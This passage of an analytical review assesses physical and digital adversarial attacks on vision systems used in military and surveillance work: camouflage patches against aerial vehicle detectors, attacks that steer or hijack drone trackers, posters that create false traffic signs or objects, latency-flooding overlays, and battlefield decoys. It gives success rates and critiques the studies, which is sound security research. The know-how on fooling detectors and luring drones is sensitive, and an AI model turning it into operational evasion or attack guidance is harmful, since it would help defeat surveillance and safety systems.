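An earlier outdoor trial shows that 100 feet is not a general limit. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues filmed cars in a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres (about 130 feet) up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet).

The team tried two designs. One was a sheet of coated paper, 119 by 84 centimetres, on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so that a driver could park between them without altering the vehicle. The team computed both patterns on YOLOv3 with full knowledge of the model, using an objective adapted from Thys and colleagues. They used photographs of the street and car park where they later tested the patches, so their attacker also knew the place and the camera's height.

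Du and colleagues divided a car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. The table compares the two cars they tested at both sites, parked in sunlight.

| Car | Roof sheet, 40 m | Roof sheet, 60 m | Ground strips, 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.509 | 0.429 |
| White | 0.285 | 0.746 | 0.748 |

The roof sheet had much less effect at 60 metres than at 40, although each site had its own pattern and surroundings. A blue car in the shade at 60 metres kept just 0.208 of its score, so distance was not the only influence. Movement mattered little. In the side street, the moving grey car kept 0.343 of its score and the moving white one kept 0.286. RAND's team considered roof patches infeasible for mobile vehicles, but they assumed a camera much farther away.

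A sheet hides a car only if it lowers the detector's score below the reporting threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the most effective sheet in the table would lower a car's score from 0.9 to about 0.23, and the detector would not report it. The least effective sheet would lower the score only to about 0.67, so the detector would still report the car.

The outdoor trial also lacked a control with random patches of the same size. Du and colleagues compared the patched cars only with bare cars. In their digital tests, random roof patches lowered objectness by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, while the computed patches lowered it by 71 and 88 per cent. Covering the roof probably explains part of the outdoor effect too.

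Five years later, Woo and Lee (2026), of Incheon National University in South Korea, returned to these designs in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Their target was again YOLOv3, by then an old detector, and they had full knowledge of the model. The three ground strips did best on the computer, reducing objectness by 85.51 per cent compared with 72.59 per cent for the roof patch, but the roof patch did better outdoors.

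However, Woo and Lee's outdoor results repeat earlier ones. They credit their table to Du and colleagues, and all eleven values and the numbers of video frames match the 2021 results. Only one trial, in which just two cars had ground strips, therefore supports the finding that the best placement differs between computer tests and street tests.

Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground work only while they line up with the car, so a small placement error or a change of viewpoint can spoil the attack. A roof patch moves with the car. Their suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it.

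The digital ranking also depends on the measure used. The detector's mean average precision was 56.2 per cent without a patch, 6.0 per cent with the roof patch and 7.5 per cent with the strips, so the roof patch was slightly better by this measure even digitally.

The same problem affects both studies' finding that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the pattern did not help the attack. That is true of the reductions in objectness, but in Woo and Lee's results, the patterns trained with simulated weather gave the lower average precision in every comparison. With the roof patch, for example, it was 4.1 per cent instead of 6.0. An attacker who wants the detector to miss cars would care more about average precision, since it reflects actual detections.

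### What reaches the camera

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculated how much of a pattern's detail a camera can record. They studied decals for the flat upper surfaces of vehicles, seen from almost directly overhead. If a decal has R coloured cells along a side of s metres, and one pixel of the image covers g metres of ground, the number of cells that fall within the width of one pixel is:

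ρ = R · g / s

Their decal had 256 cells along a 2-metre side, so each cell was about 8 millimetres wide. When one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, ρ is about 7, so each pixel averages a block of roughly seven by seven cells, and the whole decal is about 36 pixels wide. With the same camera at twice the height, it would be about 18 pixels wide.

Shrestha and colleagues removed this unusable detail while computing the pattern. They also limited the pattern to colours their printer could reproduce, which they identified by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46 per cent less vivid than those sent to the printer.

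They computed the decal with full knowledge of two models: a detector, which draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. They tested it in a simulated city. The table gives the decal's success rate against the segmentation model when vehicles are viewed from nearly overhead. This rate is the share of vehicles that the model found without the decal and missed with it.

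| Camera height | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

Each row is based on 55 to 68 views, and the whole test used only three vehicles. Across all heights, the decal's success rate also fell with viewing angle, from 28.9 per cent of views within 10 degrees of vertical to 4.0 per cent at 40 to 50 degrees and zero beyond 60 degrees. The steep decline above 30 metres resembles RAND's result, but both limits would change with a different lens or a larger pattern.

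The decal hardly worked against detectors. It hid 3 to 7 per cent of the vehicles from the four detectors tested, with either of two colour sets. An ordinary design of the same size hid 1 to 5 per cent, and computing the pattern to deceive detectors added at most 2.6 percentage points, even though the team had full knowledge of one of them. This effect is much weaker than the one Du and colleagues saw, but they measured reductions in score and attacked a different detector at a place they had already photographed.

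Shrestha and colleagues also computed a separate patch for each of 24 overhead images, without the printing limits. All 24 patches hid the vehicle from the segmentation model and erased 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single patch computed for all vehicles and views, also without the printing limits, succeeded in 58 per cent of the images and erased only 6.5 per cent of the pixels outside it. The printable version of the single patch succeeded in 42 per cent. The results suggest that a pattern made for every possible view is much weaker than one made for a known picture, which supports RAND's point about distance and angle.

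The team also printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances that corresponded to heights of 21 to 49 metres. The detector still found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs. Zero successes in 21 trials does not prove that the true rate is zero. The largest rate still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The corresponding simulated success rate was 12.1 per cent, so the experiment was too small to show whether printing had weakened the decal. The decal succeeded in one of two usable pairs from closer range. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the 13.3 per cent bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, where paint, haze and aircraft movement could change the result.

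Distance causes far less trouble when the attacker can alter the video itself. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch organisation TNO added a computed overlay to whole frames of video. The overlay changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for an operator to notice easily. The footage showed nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, each driving in a circle so that every side faced the camera in turn.

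Van Lier and colleagues computed one digital overlay using only images of vehicles 1,500 metres away. At the other distances tested, from 1,000 to 4,500 metres, it cut YOLOv3's mean average precision by a median of more than 95 per cent. Another overlay, computed from two of the nine vehicles, had a similar effect on the other seven. The detector was thus easy to fool at any of these distances, but the digital overlays kept their full resolution, whereas a printed pattern shrinks in the image with the vehicle.

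For this attack, the enemy needs full knowledge of the model to compute the overlay, and access to the camera or its video stream to apply it. RAND's team set such attacks aside because the enemy would first have to break into the system. Van Lier and colleagues agree that layered security makes success unlikely, but think the possible consequences are severe enough to make military systems an attractive target.

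### Cheaper ways to hide

Zhang and colleagues compared computed attacks with cruder methods on sound recordings, and did not test a patch against a net, smoke or a shelter. It still seems reasonable that an army can hide a vehicle more reliably in a barn or under a net than with a computed pattern, since a barn also hides it from people.

Speaker-identification software recognised the right person in an average of 82 per cent of Mandarin recordings. A computed attack reduced this to 70 per cent, adding static reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The two crude methods were more effective, but the comparison was uneven because researchers had designed the computed attack to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. The RAND team found that the attack could succeed every time against transcription if fed in digitally.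 The test is therefore weak evidence on whether a net would work better than a patch.

A computed pattern can also make a vehicle easier to find. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches to disguise cars, vans, lorries and buses in drone images. The patches were on average 24 per cent more detectable than the vehicles they were meant to hide. A defender could therefore find some camouflaged vehicles by training a second detector to look for patches. The defender would need to expect patches and have examples of them, and a new design might look quite different.

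### Tyres and stripes

In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at an air base. The tyres may have been meant to protect the aircraft from small drones, or to confuse weapons that compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft.

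Tyres break up the outline of an aircraft and are large enough to show up in less detailed images. A tyre 65 centimetres wide would span about 12 pixels at the 5.6-centimetre resolution of the decal study, and about two pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre resolution. However, bombers spend long periods parked in view of satellites, so the defender can collect plenty of pictures of tyre-covered aircraft and use them to retrain a detector.

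Russian lorries painted in stripes began appearing in May 2026. The stripes may be meant to confuse the software on Ukrainian strike drones. No published measurement shows how much either the stripes or the tyres reduce detection.

A strike drone also differs from the surveillance aircraft in RAND's scenario because it flies towards its target. A fine pattern that is invisible from 200 metres becomes clear during the approach. But at 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 30 metres in about one second, so a pattern that works only within that distance would take effect very late. Broad stripes would be visible sooner, but they would not necessarily mislead a detector.

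To measure the effect, researchers could film three lorries of the same model on the same route, one plain, one striped and one in another unfamiliar paint scheme as a control, then run several detectors on the footage. Counting how many striped and plain lorries survive at the front would be less informative, because human pilots steer many drones all the way to the target and can recognise a lorry whatever its paint.

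## Deceiving the software that follows an object through a video

Most tests of patterns meant to hide objects from detection software score each frame separately, but a guard or a drone usually acts on a track built from many frames. Tracking reduces the effect of brief misses, but an adversary can also attack the tracking itself, making the software lose the object, continue the track on a different object, or follow the right object while misjudging its distance.

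### How a tracker works

In the usual design, which Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, describe in detail, the tracker stores the position, size and proportions of each object's box, and how fast the position and size are changing. It assumes that the object keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed:

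predicted position = last position + velocity × time between frames

The detector then supplies the boxes for the new frame, and the tracker compares them with its predictions. It usually measures how well two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover and score 0.67. The tracker pairs boxes with tracks to minimize the total mismatch. Some trackers also compare the objects' appearance.

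After matching, the tracker corrects its estimate:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measured position − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1. The standard method, the Kalman filter, sets K higher when it treats detections as more reliable than predictions. The filter corrects its velocity estimate in a similar way, so one misplaced box also affects the tracker's next predicted position.

Two further settings control when a track starts and ends. For video at 30 frames per second, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation to start a track after detections in 6 consecutive frames and to drop it after 60 frames without a match. The first setting filters out brief false alarms, and the second keeps a track going when the detector briefly misses the object.

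Drones that follow one chosen person often use a simpler design. The user selects the person, and the software stores that part of the picture, then searches each new frame near the person's last position for the best match.

### How many chances video gives the defender

Zhang and colleagues at RAND argued that software could still follow a vehicle whose patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, because the detector would find it every 3.3 seconds:

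1 / (0.01 × 30) = 3.3 seconds

According to an endnote, the calculation assumes 30 frames per second and uncorrelated errors, meaning that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. It also counts single detections, whereas a tracker may require several close together.

Suppose a track needs at least 3 detections in 5 frames. If each frame has an independent 1 per cent chance of a detection, the probability for any five frames is:

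10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ = 0.00000985

Five frames last a sixth of a second, so a tracker that checked separate groups of five would start a track about once every 4.7 hours. Checking every overlapping group would shorten the wait to about 1.6 hours. If the tracker required 6 detections in a row, the average wait would be more than 1,000 years.

To follow the vehicle as RAND suggests, software would thus have to start a track from a single detection, so any false alarm could start one too. It would also have to link detections 3.3 seconds apart, and a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres in that time. Linking them may be possible on an empty desert road, but it would be much harder in traffic.

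Tracking helps more if the software was already following the vehicle before the patch took effect. Suppose the tracker drops an object after 60 missed frames in a row, and errors are independent from frame to frame. A patch that hides the vehicle in 90 per cent of frames would then take about three minutes on average to break the track, while one that hides it in 99 per cent would take only 2.8 seconds. Jia and colleagues estimated that an attack has to succeed in over 98 per cent of frames to erase an object from the tracker's output. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no attack on a detector had yet managed this.

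In real video, however, errors tend to persist. Successive frames show almost the same scene from almost the same angle, so Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) discarded many near-duplicates when preparing videos to train an attack in *FlyTrap*. In RAND's own trial, the patches stopped working above about 100 feet. A drone flying higher than that could detect the Jeep in frame after frame, and a lower one might consistently miss it.

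In a simple model, the patch works or fails for a whole second at a time, and it works in 99 seconds out of 100. It still succeeds in 99 per cent of frames, but the average waits are very different.

| Needed to start a track | Wait if errors are independent | Wait if errors last one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 detection | 3.3 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 3 detections in 5 frames | 4.7 hours | 100 seconds |
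| 6 detections in a row | More than 1,000 years | 100 seconds |

When errors persist from frame to frame, RAND's estimate is 30 times too optimistic for the defender and the 4.7-hour estimate is about 170 times too pessimistic. If each run of errors lasted a minute, the wait would grow to 100 minutes under any of the three rules. Video therefore protects the defender mainly when the view of the vehicle changes, for instance because the vehicle turns or the drone circles it. Thousands of frames of the same view may add little to the first. To show whether a pattern would defeat a tracker, an experiment should report both the share of frames missed and how long the runs of misses last.

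### Losing the track

When a tracker loses an object, an operator may notice and select it again. The loss is more serious if nobody is watching or the software has to react at once.

A system can also lose an object's history while its sensors still detect the object. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's class. It reclassified the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep past positions when an object's class changes.

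The failure in the Uber car happened without an attack, but an adversarial pattern that made a detector alternate between "lorry" and "building" could cause the same failure in a tracker with this design, even if the detector drew an accurate box in every frame.

### Moving the track to another object

Moving a track takes far fewer frames than erasing it. Jia and colleagues computed patches that removed the detector's box around a car and created a similar box slightly to one side. The false box was close enough for the tracker to match it to the car's existing track, and the correction step gave the track a false sideways velocity. Once the attack stopped, the real box could be too far from the track's predicted position to match. The tracker then continued the old track along its false path for up to two seconds, and took a fifth of a second to start a new track on the car.

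They tested this on 20 clips of driving video, using patches that existed only on the computer. The attack needed to fool the detector in only two or three frames on average. When it fooled the detector in three frames in a row, it succeeded almost every time, whereas attacks that only erased boxes succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that the test covered only scenes with one tracked object. Erasing one box and creating another in exactly the right place is much harder with a printed patch.

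Other digital attacks make a tracker confuse people whose paths cross, as in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021). Wang and colleagues object that the attacker must be able to alter the recorded frames.

One attack on tracking software needs neither an adversarial pattern nor access to the video. The attacker speeds up or slows down near another person to make the tracker's straight-line prediction wrong. The tracker may then give the attacker's identity number to the other person and assign the attacker a new one. Guards who had marked the attacker as a suspect would then be following a bystander. Defences that look for adversarial patterns do not help, because the attack uses none and the detector makes no mistake.

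In a driving simulator, computed paths succeeded every time against SORT, a simple tracker that the attacker knew fully. The same method succeeded up to 93 per cent of the time against five other trackers. In real-world trials, people used simpler movements that need no computer control, and succeeded at best 45 per cent of the time. The attacker also has to know where the camera is and which way it points. A guard watching the screen might notice the label jump from one person to the other, but software that uses only the identity number would not detect the change.

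An adversary can also move the camera instead of the object. Drones carry cameras on gimbals, motorised mounts that steady the picture by countering any movement their motion sensors measure. Sound at certain frequencies can make these sensors register movement that is not happening. The gimbal then turns the camera to compensate, which shifts everything in the picture.

*Hijacking Attacks on UAV Follow-Me Systems in Realistic Scenarios*, an earlier study by Li, Brewington and colleagues, found that gimbal instability helps an attacker. They exploited it, along with inaccurate sensor measurements, to raise the success rate of an attack on drones that follow a person from 47 to 95 per cent. In a 2026 conference poster, *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, the same team presents Banshee, which uses sound to make the camera move.

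The attacker first measures how an identical gimbal responds to sound. During the attack, a computer runs a substitute tracker, predicts where the drone and the people will be, and calculates which camera movements would put another person where the tracker looks for its target. The drone then follows that person if the attack works, or may lose its target if it only partly works.

The poster's abstract gives a success rate of 98.3 per cent in simulation, with two gimbals and five trackers. Its main text gives 96.1 per cent, combining the 80.6 per cent of cases in which the track moved to the other person with the 15.5 per cent in which the tracker lost its target. The project's website, *Banshee* (2026), gives 93.6 per cent. Whichever total is right, the 80.6 per cent figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs the drone to follow a particular decoy, because the combined figure includes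 lost targets.

Li and colleagues report an overall success rate of 95.5 per cent in attacks on an unnamed commercial drone. They attacked the drone, including its built-in tracking function, on a test bench and in flight, without knowing how its software worked. Their poster does not give separate results for the bench and flight tests, or the number of trials.

It also does not distinguish between two ways of delivering the sound. In one, a speaker acts from a distance while a camera observes the gimbal's movement. In the other, the attacker attaches a small vibrating disc and a motion sensor to the gimbal. An adversary who can touch a drone before it takes off has many simpler ways to disable it, so the threat to a military drone depends mostly on the speaker's range. The attacker must also track the drone and the people in three dimensions throughout the attack.

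### Misjudging the distance

A drone that follows a person often judges distance from the size of the person's box. An object of length s at distance d appears in the picture with length p:

p = f · s / d

where f is the camera's focal length. The drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. Xie and colleagues exploited this with FlyTrap, an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern. The person opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, and the tracker places its box around a small part of the pattern. Because the box has shrunk, the drone flies closer until the box is back to its original size. It stops at:

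d = d₀ · r · u / h

Here d₀ is the starting distance, r is the length of the false box divided by the length of the umbrella, u is the umbrella's length and h is the person's height. With a 90-centimetre umbrella, a person 1.8 metres tall and a false box half as long as the umbrella, a drone that started 12 metres away would stop 3 metres from the person.

The formula also implies that a drone would come closer if its tracker simply drew a box around an entire ordinary umbrella. Xie and colleagues checked this with a plain black umbrella, and none of their three commercial drones reacted in ten tests. Another computed pattern with similar colours also failed, which suggests that the arrangement of the successful pattern mattered.

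A small human-like shape in the pattern can hold the tracker's box, but the drone stops once that shape looks large enough. To bring the drone closer, the team simulated shorter and shorter distances while computing the pattern, so that the box would shrink onto smaller areas as finer details became visible. They tested these patterns with full knowledge of the tracker. For safety, somebody carried the drone forwards by hand until the box regained its original size. Two patterns computed this way brought the drone within half a metre in every run, while four computed without the simulated approach never did.

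That test shows that the geometry works but not how a flying drone would react, so Xie and colleagues flew each commercial drone ten times without knowing its software. They took 9 metres as the range of a net gun and 6 metres as the range of a known projector attack on a drone's cameras, and they counted a distance of half a metre as a crash.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crash |
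|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 8 of 10 |

Six successes in ten flights give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 26 to 88 per cent.

The two small drones crashed more often, but they also started much closer. Xie and colleagues suspect that the small drones lack the checks on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro performs. DroneXL (2026) notes that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensor, so it has nothing on board to check the camera against. Neither explanation has support from an experiment that changed only one feature of a drone.

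Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern resembled a standing person and did not use the simulated approach. In digital tests, this pattern also transferred best to other trackers, but its average success score was only 18.2 per cent. The patterns that best drew in a known tracker transferred less well, so an attacker who does not know the drone's software may have to accept a smaller effect.

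Printing a photograph of the person on the umbrella worked less well than printing a computed pattern, particularly in unfamiliar surroundings. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph scored an average of 12.6 per cent across four trackers, and the computed patterns scored 34.0 per cent. The score is the percentage of frames in which the false box was small enough, lay entirely on the umbrella and had high enough confidence, averaged over several thresholds.

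Xie and colleagues designed the umbrella for drones within about 20 metres. In recorded video, some patterns still shrank the box at 30 or 40 metres, but the team did not fly drones at those distances. The effect was much weaker when the umbrella pointed 30 degrees away from the camera. The person holding it must therefore notice the drone and know roughly where it is, which is hard when a police or military drone is watching through a zoom lens from hundreds of metres away. Drawing a strike drone closer would usually help the attack, unless the target had a net or another weapon ready to stop it.

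## Making a detector report a threat that is not there

An adversary can cause a false alarm by printing a computed pattern that a detector labels "tank", or by building a dummy tank. Both put the same box on the screen. With the printed pattern, the model has misclassified the image, because a person looking at it sees only a pattern. The dummy looks like a tank to a person too, so the detector has described its appearance correctly, and the mistake is to infer from that appearance that it is a working tank.

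Human review therefore helps much more against patterns than against good dummies, which deceive the guard too. A guard who opens the alert can dismiss a garish poster in a second if the system shows the picture and there is time to look.

Retraining on labelled examples can teach a model to distinguish a pattern from a tank if people can tell them apart, because the image contains information that separates them. But if a replica and the real object look identical to the camera, the training data contain the same picture under two different labels. Suppose the data include 20 real rocket launchers and 30 indistinguishable replicas. A well-calibrated model would give all 50 a score of 0.4, because 20 in 50 are real. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector would stop reporting the replicas but would also miss every launcher. At 0.3, it would report all 50, as it did before.

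### False objects on printed paper

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, tested false-object patterns outside the laboratory. The team, from the US research organisation MITRE, computed 60 patches. For each of three detectors, it made a round and a square patch for each of ten classes, including "person", "suitcase" and "laptop". The method resembles the one for hiding patches, but with the opposite goal:

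p̂ = arg min E[J(f(t(x, p)), y)]

Here x is a photograph, p is the patch, and t pastes the patch into the photograph at a random position, size and angle. f is the detector, and J measures how far its output is from reporting the chosen class y at the patch. The program searches for the patch with the lowest average J.

Twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches, each about 25 centimetres across, in public places with their phones. The patch generally filled about 2 per cent of the picture in the 1,011 photographs they took. The team counted a success when a detector drew a box on the patch with a confidence above 0.3, and ignored boxes more than twice the patch's size. The table shows the results for patches tested on the detector they were computed for.

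| Detector | Chosen label, digital | Chosen label, printed | Any label, digital | Any label, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The printed patches often produced some false object but rarely the one the attacker wanted. They produced the chosen label in 0 to 14 per cent of photographs on detectors they were not computed for. Patches worked much better when they filled more of the picture. Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object in all 11 photographs where its patch filled at least a tenth of the picture. Eleven photographs are very few, but the result suggests that a small or distant poster is as weak at creating objects as at hiding them.

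Many of the false boxes would not alarm a guard, because the detectors often labelled square patches as televisions, books or kites, and round ones as umbrellas or doughnuts. A system that alerts only on people would ignore all of these. A drone detector with a single class would label every false box a drone, so the any-label rate might better predict its false alarms. APRICOT did not include such a detector.

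The any-label rates also lack a control, since the team did not report how often an ordinary poster produces a false box. In *DisPatch*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) ran 873 of the photographs through other implementations of the three detectors and got the chosen label in 8.2 per cent of cases and any label in 42.4 per cent. They also tried an existing defence that blacks out suspected patches. In their published examples, two of the detectors still reported an object where the black pixels were, which is a reason to suspect that an ordinary poster can also produce a false box.

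A detector is much less likely to report a chosen object by accident. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) compared computed patches with random noise in digital tests on detectors for snacks and fruit. Noise patches made the detectors report the chosen product in 0.3 to 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 48 per cent for computed patches. Noise patches did hide a product in 34 to 70 per cent of cases, just by covering part of it.

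Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise patches, using photographs with computed patches pasted in. It found 98 per cent of the printed patches in their test photographs. A detector trained on patches of random noise did just as well, so both may have learned to detect bright, busy shapes rather than anything specific to the attack. Most of the models' high-scoring false alarms were on other colourful, highly textured objects.

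### Posters that look like graffiti

Later patch collections are much larger. For example, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* has 94,000 images, though it builds on two existing photo collections. The strongest recent physical results come from research on cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that look like logos or street art but that a car's software detects as traffic signs.

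The researchers filmed the posters, which were 60 centimetres square, outdoors from up to 30 metres away. On average, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3 per cent of frames. The poster for a stop sign worked in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine and 47.8 per cent at night, while the one for a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour worked in more than 96 per cent of frames in all conditions. They then drove two commercial cars past the posters without knowing how the cars' software worked. They did ten runs for each arrangement, and the false sign appeared on the car's display in 97 per cent of runs.

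In digital tests, posters from the same generator worked in less than 1 per cent of cases when the team left out the optimisation term that raises the detector's score. The new posters also transferred far better to other detectors than an older pattern computed pixel by pixel. They averaged 82.7 per cent success over eight detectors, while the older pattern averaged 17.0 per cent, although it fooled the model it was computed against in 98.6 per cent of digital tests.

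These rates are much higher than APRICOT's, perhaps partly because a traffic sign is easy to imitate on paper. It is flat, has a simple shape and is about as big as the poster. A tank or a drone looks different from each side, so the results do not show that a poster could imitate one equally well.

The team also asked 121 people whether the pictures contained a real sign. For the new posters, 21 per cent said yes, compared with 90 per cent for genuine signs and 68 per cent for an older design that included the word "STOP". The researchers do not count a genuine sign as an attack, because people and models agree about it. But the boundary between a pattern and a replica is not sharp. Some APRICOT patches contain shapes like apples, and the patches in the shop study became closer in colour to the product they imitated. A reviewer becomes less likely to reject a pattern as it comes to resemble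 the object.

Whereas a hiding pattern has to work in almost every frame to defeat a tracker, a false object only has to last long enough to start a track. If it appears in a share p of frames, independently from frame to frame, and the tracker requires six detections in a row, the average wait in frames is:

(1 − p⁶) / ((1 − p) · p⁶)

For p = 0.17, the rate for Faster R-CNN's printed patches, the wait is about 49,900 frames, or 28 minutes at 30 frames per second. But a favourable view usually lasts many frames, so a poster that works from one angle could raise an alarm each time a patrolling drone passes through it.

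### Flooding the system with false boxes

An attacker can also create so many false boxes that the system falls behind. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, computed a single digital overlay that adds phantom objects to any frame but preserves the detections of real ones, so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer. The aim is to delay the output, which makes the effect closer to jamming than to a false alarm.

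The overlay exploits the step that removes duplicate boxes. In the worst case, the software compares every pair of boxes, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of such attacks by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites one that raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000. That could raise the number of comparisons from 5,050 to about 180 million.

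The delay was far smaller than that suggests, partly because graphics processors can do many comparisons at once. Processing time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds per frame, so the system could still handle 24 frames a second. The slowdown would hardly affect a guard, though it might matter to an interceptor steering by the video. The attack also left the detector finding only 18 per cent of the real objects, and those misses would probably do more harm than the delay.

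EVADE, an independent evaluation that the survey discusses, tested four published attacks on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or sizes. EVADE concluded that they could not cause delays of 100 to 500 milliseconds if a graphics processor removes the duplicate boxes. Gu and colleagues point out that EVADE based this conclusion on timings with artificial numbers of boxes and did not run every attack on every device. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach two seconds with YOLOv5, which passes on up to 25,000 boxes, but would stay below half a second with YOLOv8, which passes on at most 8,000.

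False boxes cannot slow down newer detectors that skip duplicate removal, but they can still overload the tracker, which compares each of D detections with each of T existing tracks, or T · D pairs per frame. Unmatched tracks stay in memory for a while, so T grows as new false boxes appear. One digital attack covered by the survey raised the average number of stored tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds per frame.

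In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. When their overlay changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, total processing time with a common tracker rose by 9 to 47 per cent, and the system still finished every frame within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second. With changes of up to 32 levels, the time rose as much as 13.5-fold with another tracker, and the system missed every deadline. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector and access to the digital frames.

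Projected light can deliver such an attack without access to the frames. The survey lists a projector attack on driving software with an average delay of 2.5 seconds and a 97 per cent collision rate, but the collision rate comes from a simulator. A projector also has to be bright enough to show in daylight and needs a surface within reach, so it is poorly suited to attacking a camera that watches the sky.

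### Mannequins, mock-ups and painted aircraft

Dummy weapons deceived people long before armies had detectors. In 2022, Ukraine got Russia to fire missiles at wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket launcher. It is therefore hard to tell from a photograph of a dummy whether its builders meant to fool software or people.

In November 2026, Ukrainian media reported dummy positions along roads in the occupied part of the country. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes photographs of pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniform and helmets, next to mock machine guns. The trucks are made to look like the mobile groups that Russia uses to shoot down drones. The monitoring channel Exilenova+ also reported mannequins in small roadside shelters and dugouts. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian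 drones* (2026) describes a video of dummy gunners on vehicles that no longer run.

UNN reports that the dummies are probably meant to deceive the Hornet-2, an American drone that, according to Russian military bloggers, can identify targets by itself. It also says there is no reliable data on whether the dummies work. Focus' *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* notes that the original source gave no reason for the dummies, and that the link to AI is an assumption by analysts at Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence site. None of the three reports describes a drone attacking a dummy position.

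Russian forces had already used mannequins against drones with human pilots. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, which retells a Telegraph report from October 2024, describes uniformed mannequins lined up in a wood, one of them apparently holding a launcher. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House suggested that the mannequins could make pilots doubt their targets, since Russian soldiers often play dead when a drone appears. The roadside dummies may be the same tactic. They could also be meant to make a road look guarded, or to draw fire away from the real mobile groups, which Ukrainian drones had attacked in May.

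Новини Донбасу's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті* reports that a Russian Lancet strike drone hit a mock-up of a Leopard 2A6 tank in Ukraine's Sumy region. The mock-up evidently passed for a target, but the report does not say whether an operator or software selected it, so the strike does not establish that the replica fooled an AI detector.

In April 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence reported that Russia had painted outlines of Su-30 fighters at the occupied Kirovske air base, and similar decoys at a dozen or more other bases. From directly overhead, a good painting could fool both people and detectors. The painting casts no shadow, and a second picture from another angle could show that it is flat, but a detector that works on a single overhead image can judge only by shape and colours. The ministry saw the paintings as a response to Ukrainian attacks. There is no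 public evidence of how any detection software classified them.

### How long a replica works

An October 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that a new decoy may deceive an automated classifier during a "window of first exposure", which ends once the enemy has confirmed examples and retrains the classifier to label the decoy as a fake. The author expects the window to be short, but adds that even a rejected decoy uses analysts' attention or computing capacity.

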